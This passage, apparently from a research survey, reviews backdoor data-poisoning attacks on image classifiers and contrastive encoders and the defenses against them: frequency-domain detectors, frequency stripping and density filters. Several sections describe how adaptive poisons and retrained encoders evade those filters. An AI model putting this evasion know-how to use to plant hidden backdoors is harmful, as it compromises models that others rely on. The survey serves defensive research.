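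To measure strength, they trained 100,000 small networks on random halves of CIFAR-10 and estimated how much each training image affected the output on every other image. For each of eight supervised attacks, they removed the highest-scoring images and retrained. Accuracy on triggered images rose from as low as 11% to between 83% and 85%. In one attack with a 1.5% poisoning rate, it rose from 20% to 85%, compared with 31% after using spectral signatures and 20% after using SPECTRE. Accuracy on clean images fell by about one to three points.

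The method would be hard to transfer to contrastive pretraining. It measures a classifier's margin, which an encoder trained without labels does not have, so a defender would need another measure of output. Training time is a bigger obstacle, since a single pretraining run in the PatchSearch tests took about 16 hours, and 100,000 runs in sequence would take about 180 years.

Still, the objection rules out only a filter that works on every conceivable attack. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) prove a similar result in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, showing that detection with no knowledge of the adversary is impossible unless the data can take only a very small number of values. They add that this does not rule out detection in specific scenarios. ASSET's results on CTRL are an example of such detection.

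A defender may also be glad to remove a natural backdoor, such as the duplicated birthday cakes that Huang and colleagues found. But a filter that removed every strong feature would discard antlers, which an encoder needs to recognize deer.

Natural and planted triggers also differ in the harm they can do. A person who checks images will notice a tennis ball in a picture of a ship, but may miss a 3% change in each pixel. However, hats and tennis balls appear naturally in photographs, while photographs rarely share one fixed periodic pattern in their color channels, so a defender can search the images for such a pattern without training an encoder.

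## Looking for triggers in the frequency content of images

A search of the images themselves needs no labels, and it works the same way whether or not the backdoor has formed. The usual approach is to rewrite each image as a set of frequencies. (Spectral signatures, despite its name, examines embeddings and ignores image frequencies.)

### How an invisible pattern becomes conspicuous

CTRL plants its trigger with the discrete cosine transform, and a defender can use the same transform to look for it. For a row of eight pixels f(0) to f(7), it gives the strength of wave u as

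$$F(u) = c(u)\sum_{j=0}^{7} f(j)\cos\!\left[\frac{\pi (j+0.5)\,u}{8}\right], \qquad c(0)=\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{8}},\quad c(u)=\tfrac{1}{2}\ \text{for } u>0$$

For a whole image, the transform does this along both the rows and the columns. A row that brightens smoothly might have the values 100, 102, 104 and so on up to 114. Adding 1 to the first pixel, subtracting 1 from the second, and continuing to alternate changes the row to 101, 101, 105, 105, 109, 109, 113, 113. No one would see the difference on a scale of 0 to 255, but the wave strengths change as follows.

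| Wave u | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original row | 302.6 | −12.9 | 0 | −1.3 | 0 | −0.4 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Altered row | 302.6 | −12.4 | 0 | −0.7 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.5 |

Wave 0 is the overall brightness, and wave 7 is the finest ripple the row can hold. The alternating pattern barely affects the broad waves but makes wave 7 about 25 times as strong.

The pattern stands out partly because photographs contain little fine detail. In a photograph, a wave with twice the frequency of another has, on average, about half the strength. A periodic pattern also puts all its energy into a few waves. Suppose the fine detail in a 32×32 image shifts a typical pixel by n and is spread evenly over the 1,024 waves. The transform preserves the total squared size, so each wave has a strength of about n. If a pattern is a single wave that shifts a typical pixel by a, that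 wave has a strength of 32a. When a is only a quarter of n, the surrounding detail hides the pattern from the eye, but its wave is eight times as strong as the others. In a 224×224 image, it would be 56 times as strong.

### A detector trained on imitation triggers

Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021) introduced this kind of inspection for backdoors in *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*. They averaged the spectra of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, first clean and then with each of seven triggers from supervised attacks, and did the same with 1,000 face photographs and six triggers. Every trigger left strong high-frequency traces, though for different reasons. A pasted square has sharp edges, blending two unrelated pictures makes neighboring pixels differ more, and some invisible perturbations are themselves high-frequency noise.

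Their detector is a small network that classifies a single image as clean or altered from its frequency map. The team trained it without any real triggers. Half of the training images were clean, and the team altered the rest by adding a random white block, a random colored block, Gaussian noise, a random shadow or a faint copy of another image.

On test sets that were half poisoned, the detector caught 98.5% of triggered images on average. The false positive rates (FPR) in the table are calculated from the reported accuracy and detection rates.

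| Dataset | Triggered images caught | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.5–100% | 2.3% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 92.6–100% | 12% |
| Faces (PubFig) | 96.9–100% | about 1.4% |

On CIFAR-10, a detector trained on raw pixels caught between 0% and 72% of poisoned images, so the frequency transform made a large difference. If the frequency-based detector's CIFAR-10 rates held at 1% poisoning, a defender would remove nearly all 500 poisons and lose about 1,140 clean images.

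The detector needs clean images similar to the ones it will inspect. When Zeng and colleagues trained it on CIFAR-10 and applied it to traffic signs, it still detected nearly every trigger but flagged about 63% of the clean signs. Fine-tuning with 100 clean signs reduced this false-positive rate to about 17%, but detection of the blended trigger fell from 96% to 46%.

### Smoothing the trigger

The same team then designed triggers without high-frequency traces. Blurred random patches and natural pictures worked poorly, with an average attack success rate (ASR) of 76% and a noticeable loss of clean accuracy. An optimized pattern worked better. The team built it up in small steps, using a trained classifier to choose each step and smoothing each one before adding it. With 10% of the training set poisoned, this trigger reached an ASR of about 97% on CIFAR-10 and 98% on traffic signs.

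The original detector caught only 55.3% of the traffic-sign images with the smooth trigger, though it flagged far fewer clean signs (about 11%, judging by the reported F1 score). Rejecting flagged images at test time lowered the ASR to 41%. After the team fine-tuned the detector on the smooth trigger, it caught 85.5%, and the ASR fell to 13% whether they used the detector on test images or to clean the training set. For CIFAR-10, they report only the detection accuracy after fine-tuning, which was 82.5%.

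The recovery is a best case because the detector had trained on the same trigger it had to find, though it also caught 89% of images with simpler smoothed triggers it had not seen. When the team had earlier fine-tuned the detector on one blurred pattern, it did not generalize to any other pattern.

Avoiding high frequencies can make a trigger easier to see. In supervised tests by Yue and colleagues, a high-frequency trigger reached an ASR of 97% with a structural similarity to the original image of 0.95. A lower-frequency trigger needed much larger changes to reach 88%, and its similarity was 0.86. *Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain* (Hammoud and Ghanem, 2021) describes the smooth triggers of Zeng and colleagues as visible. However, *LADDER* (2024) presents a low-frequency trigger that changes images only slightly. Averaged over 1,000 test images, its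 spectrum showed no anomaly, while the spectra of competing triggers did.

### The detector in other hands

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), an outside team, got much weaker results in *VDC* when they ran the detector as a training-set filter on labeled data in which 9% to 10% of the images were poisoned. The poisoned images had wrong labels, but the detector ignores labels, so its results should carry over to unlabeled data better than those of most supervised filters.

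| Trigger | CIFAR-10, TPR | CIFAR-10, FPR | ImageNet-100, TPR | ImageNet-100, FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible square | 89.0% | 18.7% | 1.5% | 1.6% |
| Superimposed picture | 82.8% | 18.7% | 1.3% | 1.6% |
| Optimized visible patch (TrojanNN) | 100% | 11.4% | 95.1% | 1.6% |
| Periodic stripes | 48.1% | 20.8% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Hidden pattern, different in each image (SSBA) | 85.8% | 19.8% | 3.4% | 1.6% |
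| Slight warping of the image | 40.0% | 20.6% | 0.04% | 1.6% |

On ImageNet-100, the detector did no better than chance on most triggers, including the visible square. This is surprising because larger images should make the traces easier to see, as Zeng and colleagues found with faces. One possible cause is that the outside team gave the detector clean data amounting to 4% of the dataset, whereas its designers had used a full clean training set. A detector also has to tolerate more natural variation in ImageNet photographs than in portraits.

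The periodic stripes are the closest match to CTRL in this test, because they also add one repeating pattern to the whole image. The detector caught them at little more than twice its false positive rate on CIFAR-10. But those stripes are probably much broader than CTRL's, and a detector looking for excess fine detail would catch CTRL's more easily.

### A fixed frequency trigger at 1% poisoning

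CTRL follows earlier frequency-based attacks on supervised models. FTrojan places its trigger in the middle or high frequencies of the color channels, according to *WPDA* (2024). Hammoud and Ghanem measured which frequencies a clean network was most sensitive to, then wrote fixed values into them. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned and mislabeled, their attack success rate was 99.4%, and clean accuracy did not fall. Like CTRL, these attacks change the same frequencies in every poisoned image, so an inspector can look for that repeated pattern.

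The published heatmaps make triggers look easier to find than they are, because they compare clean images with images that all carry the trigger, whereas a real training set is mostly clean. The table shows what the average strength at the raised frequency would be if clean images averaged 1 and poisons had a strength of 10. No one has checked this assumption for CTRL.

| Images in the average | Share of poisons | Average strength |
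|---|---|---|
| Poisons only | 100% | 10 |
| Target class of CIFAR-10 | 10% | 1.9 |
| All of CIFAR-10 | 1% | 1.09 |
| Web collection | 0.01% | 1.0009 |

A 9% rise in one cell would be hard to see in a heatmap whose values differ by factors of hundreds. A program could still find it by comparing each frequency with its neighbors, since the sampling error over 50,000 images should be below 1%. A rise of 0.09% in a web collection would probably be hidden by traces of image compression and resizing.

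Averages are a poor way to find rare poisons. Checking each frequency separately for a small group of images with extreme values should work better. If one clean image in a thousand exceeded the cutoff at the frequency the trigger raises, a filter on CIFAR-10 would discard about 50 clean images together with nearly all 500 poisons. In a collection of 142 million images, it would discard about 142,000 clean images, or 0.1% of the data, to catch about 14,000 poisons. This calculation is optimistic because checking the other frequencies would add false positives. A weaker trigger would also make the poisons harder to separate from clean images.

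The inspector also has to use the right image size. In one version of the trigger, Li and colleagues divided the image into blocks and raised the same high-frequency bands in each. If the blocks are smaller than the image, the inspector can apply the transform to blocks of the same size and get many repeated measurements from each image. Web images come in many sizes, and resizing changes a pattern's frequency, so the poisons may no longer appear at the same one.

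The choice of color channel matters even more. CTRL leaves brightness unchanged, so an inspector who converts images to grayscale would see almost no sign of the trigger. Adding an amount δ to both color channels (Cb and Cr) at one pixel raises red by about 1.40δ and blue by 1.77δ, and lowers green by 1.06δ. Brightness is the weighted sum 0.299 red + 0.587 green + 0.114 blue, so these changes cancel, though rounding may leave a small trace. An inspector should therefore transform the two color channels separately.

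A 2026 attack on supervised models gives a reason to expect the pattern to be easy to see there. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Checkerboard*, looked for the fixed pattern δ that differs most from the natural variation of images, which means maximizing

$$\delta^{\top}\Sigma_x^{-1}\delta$$

where Σ_x is the covariance of clean images. The score is high when the pattern lies in directions where photographs vary little. The team limited the search to brightness because it might otherwise favor color patterns, which are distinctive but might not be a stable cue for different networks. Under a simple model of natural images, the best brightness pattern is a pixel-by-pixel checkerboard, the finest ripple possible. Adding it to 20 CIFAR-10 images at a limit of 10/255 gave an ASR of 95.7%.

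The same score measures how visible a pattern is to an inspector who knows what clean images look like. So for fixed patterns, the property that helps a network learn the trigger also helps a defender find it. This is an inference from supervised learning, and the CTRL paper complicates it by reporting that lower frequencies make the attack more effective but easier to notice.

### What an optimized trigger leaves to inspect

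BLTO changes each image differently, so there is no single frequency to look for. In a 32×32 image, a change limited to 8/255 per pixel would add at most 8 to the strength of a typical frequency if its energy were spread evenly, but up to 256 if it were concentrated in one frequency. BLTO therefore mostly lacks the concentration that makes CTRL's pattern conspicuous.

An inspector could still look for a change in the shape of the spectrum. Clean images differ greatly in how much texture they contain, so a trigger's extra energy would stand out only at frequencies where photographs have very little. Zeng and colleagues point out that generator networks often leave high-frequency artifacts when they enlarge small internal maps into full images. BLTO's generator might leave them too, but no one seems to have published an average spectrum of its poisons.

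SSBA, which was tested in the *VDC* comparison, is roughly analogous to BLTO because it also uses a network to hide a different pattern in each image. The detector caught 86% of SSBA poisons on CIFAR-10 and 3% on ImageNet-100. However, SSBA's network was trained to hide a message, while BLTO's was trained to imitate the target class, which should make its changes look more natural. Sun and colleagues also found that BLTO survived blur, so at least part of the signal that makes it work lies outside the finest frequencies, and a detector that looks only at those could miss it.

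Apparently no one has published a test of frequency inspection on CTRL, BLTO or similar poisons in an unlabeled pretraining set, even in work from 2025 and 2026. CTRL's designers tried several defenses, none based on frequencies. *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* reports that its trigger withstands JPEG compression and two kinds of noise, but lists no frequency detector. *DEFUSE* reviews backdoor detectors for self-supervised encoders, covering clustering, density, fine-tuning and reconstruction, but also mentions no frequency detector.

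The missing experiment on CTRL would need only the poisoned images and a few minutes of computation, plus a pretraining run to confirm that the attack works.

### Stripping frequencies from every image

A defender can alter the suspicious frequencies in all images without first searching for triggers. *Defending Against Repetitive Backdoor Attacks on Semi-supervised Learning* (Lee, Kao and colleagues, 2024) tests this with a method called UPure. In semi-supervised learning, a small labeled set guides training on a large unlabeled one. The attacker in this test poisons 0.2% of the data, all of it unlabeled. UPure converts each unlabeled image into its frequency components, changes a square block of the highest frequencies, and converts the result back into an image. It can set the block to zero, replace it with a block from another image, or add noise to it.

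Yue and colleagues instead filtered only the test images of a supervised model trained on unfiltered data. All results in the table are for CIFAR-10, and "n/r" marks a value the paper does not report.

| Treatment | Trigger | ASR before | ASR after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UPure, added noise | Invisible, of the FTrojan and CTRL type | 91.2% | 0.0% | 94.4% | 92.9% |
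| UPure, added noise | Visible repeating pattern | 97.5% | 0.0% | 92.8% | 91.1% |
| UPure, set to zero | Visible repeating pattern | 97.5% | 0.7% | 92.8% | 90.5% |
| UPure, taken from another image | Visible repeating pattern | 97.5% | 0.0% | 92.8% | 88.9% |
| Gaussian filter at test time (Yue and colleagues) | Chosen to withstand filters | 91.0% | 86.1% | 90.6% | 57.3% |
| Filter at test time (Yue and colleagues) | Higher frequencies | 97.2% | 4.3% | 90.3% | n/r |

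UPure lowered accuracy by 1.5 points on the invisible trigger, compared with 33 points for the Gaussian filter that Yue and colleagues tested. Timing probably explains most of the difference, because a model trained on sharp images does badly on blurred ones, while a model that trains on altered images can adapt to them. Yue and colleagues' results also show that the attacker's choice of frequencies matters a great deal.

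Lee and colleagues prefer added noise to zeroing because zeroing left an ASR of 0.7%. That figure is probably ordinary error, since a clean classifier with 91% accuracy would wrongly assign about 1% of the other images to any given class. The ASRs of exactly 0% with added noise are harder to explain because the noise was so weak. The reported image quality implies that it changed a typical pixel by about 1.4 levels out of 255, compared with nearly 6 for zeroing. Further tests could check whether noise this weak destroys the trigger or whether something else in the training setup contributes.

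The results also varied with the learning method. With ReMixMatch, another semi-supervised method, UPure left an ASR of 29.6% on CIFAR-10, and on CIFAR-100 it lowered accuracy from 72.6% to 61.8%. No one seems to have tried UPure in contrastive pretraining, and the closest evidence there is that blurring disabled CTRL. The mechanism should carry over, because UPure weakens the pattern before training starts, but the loss of accuracy might differ.

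Unlike a filter, stripping has no false positives, does not depend on the poisoning rate, and protects against poisons that no detector could single out. Some stripping may already happen to web images, because JPEG files usually store color at reduced resolution, which would remove the finest color patterns. With stripping, however, as with blur, the defender does not learn which images are poisoned.

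An attacker can move the trigger to frequencies the defender keeps. Yang and colleagues report that zeroing the high frequencies weakened their checkerboard trigger but not a lower-frequency version of it, and also lowered clean accuracy. Hammoud and Ghanem proposed two defenses that alter the spectrum and described how an attacker could get around them. *Low-Frequency Black-Box Backdoor Attack via Evolutionary Algorithm* (2024) reports that ordinary image processing disabled FTrojan, and proposes a trigger in the low frequencies, which carry so much of an image's content that removing them would ruin the images for training. BLTO would probably also survive the removal of high frequencies, since blurring had little effect on it.

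## Attacks designed with a filter in view

Researchers call an attack adaptive if its designer knew which defense it would face. Most of the tests described so far ran filters on attacks designed for other purposes. If such an attack gets past a filter, the cause may be a poorly chosen setting or a weak backdoor, and a small change to the filter might catch it. A successful attack built against the filter is stronger evidence, because it shows that poisons can work without leaving the trace the filter detects.

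For the same reason, a high detection rate on older attacks is a poor guide to how well a filter will detect an adaptive one. The older attacks leave a trace that their designers had no reason to remove. For example, the frequency detector of Zeng and colleagues caught nearly every older trigger but only about half of the traffic signs with their smoothed trigger.

### Poisons that pass five filters

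Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, studied linear classifiers trained on labeled data. Their attacker can only add data, up to 3% of the training set, but knows the clean data, the test set and the training procedure. The attacker aims to raise the overall error rate, so there is no trigger. The defender removes the 5% of each class that a filter finds most suspicious and trains on the rest.

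The team tried five filters, one at a time. The filters measure a point's distance from its class average, its distance from that average along the line joining the two class averages, its training loss, its distance from the few directions that capture most of the data, and its distance to its fifth-nearest neighbor. None of the existing attacks they tested got past these filters.

The adaptive attacks placed the poisons close together, so that each had near neighbors and the classifier was more likely to fit them. They also searched for harmful poisons only among points that the filters would accept. On a set of Enron emails, a classifier trained on clean data misjudged 2.9% of messages. An earlier attack raised this to only 10.0% because the loss filter caught many of its poisons. Requiring the poisons to have a low loss raised the error to 23.7%. On movie reviews, the error rose from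 11.9% to 29.2%.

In the tests, the neighbor filter and the filter based on the main directions contributed so little that the attacker could have ignored them. The filter along the line between the classes mattered more. On images of handwritten ones and sevens, the attack barely raised the error with that filter in place, but without it, 1% poisoned data raised the error from 0.7% to 4%.

Clustering the poisons helps them evade a filter that removes isolated points, but it would expose them to the density filters for contrastive learning, which remove the most tightly packed points. An attacker therefore has to know which kind of point the defender will remove.

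### Poisons that do not form a separate cluster

Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, designed backdoors to evade filters that look for a separate group of poisons among the embeddings. Their attacker also only adds data, and the victim trains a classifier with labels. To reduce the separation, the attacker adds the trigger to some images but keeps their correct labels, so the network cannot rely on the trigger alone. The attacker also uses weakened, varied versions of the trigger in the training images and the full trigger only at test time.

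The team used 150 mislabeled poisons on CIFAR-10, or 0.3% of the training set. Each cell in the table gives the share of these poisons that the filter removed, followed by the attack success rate (ASR) after retraining.

| Filter | Blended picture | Blended picture, adapted | Patch | Patch, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | –, 89.0% | –, 76.5% | –, 99.9% | –, 97.5% |
| Spectral signatures | 53.8%, 58.6% | 13.3%, 62.0% | 98.0%, 1.3% | 10.0%, 93.1% |
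| Activation clustering | 0%, 87.8% | 0%, 76.0% | 100%, 1.1% | 0%, 97.5% |
| SCAn | 0%, 87.8% | 0%, 78.2% | 99.1%, 1.0% | 0%, 97.5% |
| SPECTRE | 96.4%, 5.7% | 6.9%, 69.0% | 100%, 0.8% | 0%, 94.8% |

The ordinary blended-picture attack shows why evading a filter by accident is weak evidence that poisons are undetectable. Activation clustering and SCAn were too crude to find any of its poisons, but SPECTRE, which looks for the same kind of separation, found 96.4%. The adapted version left so little separation that all four filters failed. For patches, every filter removed at least 98% of the ordinary poisons but at most 10% of the adapted ones, so the results on ordinary poisons did not predict this failure.

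The adaptation weakens the attack. With no correctly labeled trigger images, the blended attack had an ASR of 89.0%, and SPECTRE removed 67.3% of its poisons. With 200 such images, SPECTRE removed none, but the ASR before filtering fell to 74.1%. With 450, it fell to 56.5%. Using fewer poisons was not enough by itself, since SPECTRE still removed 84% of them when the ordinary attack used only 50. Using many more poisons made the adapted attacks easier to detect. Qi and colleagues also found that poisons and clean images still differed somewhat when they used full knowledge of which images were poisoned to separate them, so a better filter might catch some of the poisons that were missed.

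### What carries over to unlabeled data

The correctly labeled trigger images have no direct counterpart in contrastive pretraining, because the attacker has no labels to assign. The closest equivalent would be to also add the trigger to images of other classes. This would probably weaken the backdoor, which depends on the trigger appearing mainly with the target class. The attacker also needs this less, since contrastive training already mixes the poisons with clean target-class images.

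Two techniques that Qi and colleagues chose to evade filters carry over to self-supervised pretraining. CTRL uses a weaker trigger during training than at test time, and BLTO varies the trigger from image to image. Neither attack was built against a particular filter.

Unlike the attackers of linear classifiers, attackers of pretraining also have to guess what the defender's encoder will learn. *Training set cleansing of backdoor poisoning by self-supervised representation learning* (2022) tests this with a filter for labeled data that first trains a SimCLR encoder without using the labels. The attacker knows the filter and the whole training set but has to train a substitute encoder to find a trigger that moves images toward the target class. The paper reports that the filter still worked.

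That result is weaker evidence of robustness than it may seem, because the defense's own designers built the attack. Their trigger also sat in a fixed corner of the image, where random cropping often removes it. BLTO's whole-image trigger, also trained against a substitute encoder, worked on several pretraining methods.

### Attackers who train the encoder

DRUPE is the best-known adaptive attack on self-supervised encoders. In *Distribution Preserving Backdoor Attack in Self-supervised Learning*, Tao, Wang and colleagues noticed that earlier attacks leave the embeddings of triggered images far from those of clean images and nearly identical to one another. DRUPE's attacker retrains a clean encoder with an objective that suppresses both patterns, then releases the retrained encoder. The trigger is a visible patch.

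The team compared DRUPE with BadEncoder and with two attacks from supervised learning, WB and AdvEmbed, which reduce the first trace but not the second. The table covers encoders pretrained on CIFAR-10 and later applied to traffic signs. Similarity is the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of triggered images; for clean images it was 0.23 to 0.31. Distance is the gap between the triggered and clean embeddings relative to the spread of the clean ones.

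| Attack | ASR | Similarity | Distance | Triggered images caught by Beatrix | Backdoored encoders caught by DECREE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 99.3% | 0.99 | 12.95 | 987 of 1,000 | 10 of 10 |
| WB | 98.6% | 0.97 | 1.98 | 121 of 1,000 | 10 of 10 |
| AdvEmbed | 94.9% | 0.98 | 2.67 | 0 of 1,000 | 10 of 10 |
| DRUPE | 97.2% | 0.34 | 0.92 | 80 of 1,000 | 0 of 10 |

Beatrix wrongly flagged about 50 of 1,000 clean images each time, so 80 is only slightly better than chance. WB and AdvEmbed evaded Beatrix, but DECREE detected all of their encoders because the triggered embeddings were still close together. An attacker who suppresses one trace can still fail against a defender who checks for another. DRUPE suppressed both traces and lost about two points of attack success rate.

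DRUPE shows that an encoder can contain a working backdoor without the embeddings of triggered images standing out from the rest. It does not show that a data poisoner could achieve this, because DRUPE's attacker writes the training objective and a training-set filter would have nothing to examine.

An attack that passes today's detectors may also be caught by later ones. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) reproduced DRUPE with its official code and inspected the classifiers built on the encoders. An existing detector was 4% accurate, and the paper's improved version was 60% accurate. Tao and colleagues themselves found that retraining the whole network on the later task, instead of only the last layers, cut the attack success rate from 96.7% to 48.6% in one setting.

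*Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) implants a backdoor in a pretrained encoder, then trains the encoder not to respond to the trigger before releasing it. The backdoor returns when the victim fine-tunes the encoder on their own clean data. On one set of satellite images, the fine-tuned network assigned 94.1% of triggered images to the target class, compared with 25.3% for the best earlier attack of this kind that aimed at a chosen class.

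The team tried seven defenses, including DECREE and DeDe. Six either failed to remove the backdoor reliably or reduced accuracy too much, and the seventh detects and repairs only CLIP models. None of the seven filters a training set. Filtering the fine-tuning data would not help because those images are clean, and the victim never sees the data the attacker used. Like DRUPE, this attack is a reason to care where an encoder comes from, but it does not show whether poisons can evade training-set filters.

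### An attacker who only poisons unlabeled data

The 2026 attack in *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* uses the data-poisoning threat model, in which the attacker alters a small share of the images but cannot change the architecture, the loss or any training setting. Contrastive clustering trains an encoder without labels while sorting the images into groups. In one version of the attack, the attacker knows the victim's model. In another, the attacker has to rely on a substitute.

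"Hidden" in the paper's title refers to the encoder's normal behavior on clean images, which almost every backdoor preserves. The paper requires the trigger to be localized but not imperceptible. The attacker's stated goals are to keep clean performance high and to distort how the model groups triggered images, and don't include evading a training-set filter. PatchSearch and PoisonCAM were built to find localized triggers, so these poisons may be easier to filter than CTRL's.

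The paper's own defense trains a new network to imitate the poisoned one on a small set of clean, unlabeled images. This recovers much of the clustering performance but does not fully remove the trigger's effect.

### What it would cost to evade a density filter

No one seems to have published a data-poisoning attack built against a density filter. Li and colleagues tested their filter with existing triggers. Zhu and colleagues tested theirs mainly with CTRL, the random patch and CorruptEncoder, which all predate it. DRUPE does suppress density, but only when the attacker controls training.

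To look ordinary to such a filter, poisons would have to lie about as far apart as clean images. In the simplified model from the CTRL paper, with a trigger weight of α, a spread of σ among clean target-class embeddings and a spread of s in the trigger's own embedding, two poisons are as far apart as two clean images when

$$s = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2-\alpha}{\alpha}}$$

This is 1.73σ at α = 0.5 and 3σ at α = 0.2.

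Suppose all embeddings have length 1 and two clean images of the same class have an average similarity of 0.75, so that σ² is 0.25. At α = 0.5, s² must be 0.75, so two different images carrying the trigger have an average similarity of 0.25. Their average similarity to clean images of trucks, the target class, can be at most 0.43, compared with 0.87 for a trigger that gives every image the same embedding.

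If the attacker adds the trigger to a picture of a ship, and ships are unrelated to both trucks and the trigger, the resulting image has an average similarity of 0.38 to clean ships. Its similarity to trucks is up to 0.43 with the fixed trigger but at most 0.22 with the varied one. A classifier would probably label the image a truck with the fixed trigger and a ship with the varied one, so in this example the varied trigger evades the filter but the backdoor fails.

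The real loss in attack success is probably smaller. The poisons only need to be less dense than the densest clean images, not as spread out as average ones, and a stronger trigger at test time could recover some of it. However, Tao and colleagues report a similar conflict for attackers who control training. Pushing triggered images apart lowers the ASR because it also pushes them away from the target. DRUPE avoids this by spreading the targets out as well, which a data poisoner cannot do directly.

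Contrastive training's uniformity pressure already pushes the poisons apart somewhat, but only within a batch. With SimCLR's default batch of 4,096 images and 1% poisoning, a batch contains about 41 poisons, or 82 views. An encoder that detected only the trigger would narrow the candidates for a view's partner from 8,191 to 81, which would lower the loss on poisons from 9.0 to 4.4. To lower it further, the encoder has to distinguish the poisons by the rest of the image.

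At 0.1% poisoning, a batch would contain about four poisons, and the trigger alone would reduce the loss to about 1.9. Rare poisons are therefore under less of this pressure and may cluster more tightly, but a filter also has fewer of them to find.

Uniformity thus helps an attacker who wants the poisons spread out, but by Sun and colleagues' account it also weakens the backdoor, and it did not stop CTRL's poisons from packing tightly. It weakens the backdoor less when the trigger varies with the image, because the variation helps the encoder tell poisons apart. BLTO trains its generator under this pressure toward uniformity, so among existing attacks not designed to evade a density filter, it is the most likely to do so.

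### Combining filters with other defenses

Defenders can respond to adaptive attacks by combining defenses that depend on different traces. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* recommends layering defenses and testing them against adaptive attackers. The most developed combination for contrastive learning uses the density filter of Li and colleagues, then retraining and pruning.

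Zhu and colleagues compared this combination with their own method, DIFT, which works during training. The table shows the results for CTRL with SimCLR. Each cell gives the ASR, then the accuracy on clean images.

| Dataset | No defense | Filter and retrain | Filter, retrain and prune | DIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.0%, 87.4% | 47.4%, 87.0% | 13.1%, 86.0% | 2.0%, 87.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 96.2%, 49.4% | 74.7%, 47.9% | 35.3%, 46.1% | 0.7%, 48.1% |
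| ImageNet-100 | 49.1%, 50.2% | 37.1%, 46.0% | 19.2%, 45.1% | 5.3%, 45.9% |

DIFT's ASR was also 5.3% or lower with MoCo and BYOL. The comparison somewhat understates how well the older filter can work. Its 47.4% on CIFAR-10 is close to Li and colleagues' result with their stricter DBSCAN setting, but their looser setting left 13.3% without any pruning.

Pruning may account for most of the older combination's effect. When Li and colleagues pruned a backdoored CIFAR-10 encoder without first filtering its data, ASR was 14.3% and accuracy was 80.4%, compared with 12.6% and 79.6% for the full combination. However, the range of pruning cutoffs that worked was about a sixth as wide as in supervised learning, and the team chose the cutoff from the curve of clean accuracy. A different method, which prunes neurons that stay inactive on clean images, did not work because accuracy and ASR fell together.

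These tests all used attacks whose designers did not know about the defense. How hard a combined defense would be to evade depends on how its parts fit together. DIFT starts from images that are both densely packed and far from its trusted examples. Requiring both traits reduces false positives, but an attacker then only has to remove one of them. If detection fails, the later steps fail too, because they work only on the detected poisons. Without the step that pushes those poisons apart, the ASR on CIFAR-10 was 86.4%.

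A defender can prune the model, blur the images or strip frequencies before training without knowing which images are poisoned, so an attacker who gets past the density filter would still have to deal with these defenses. The defender can also adapt to a known attack. Chen and colleagues disabled their own Noisy Alignment attack by changing how images are cropped, but this greatly reduced accuracy.
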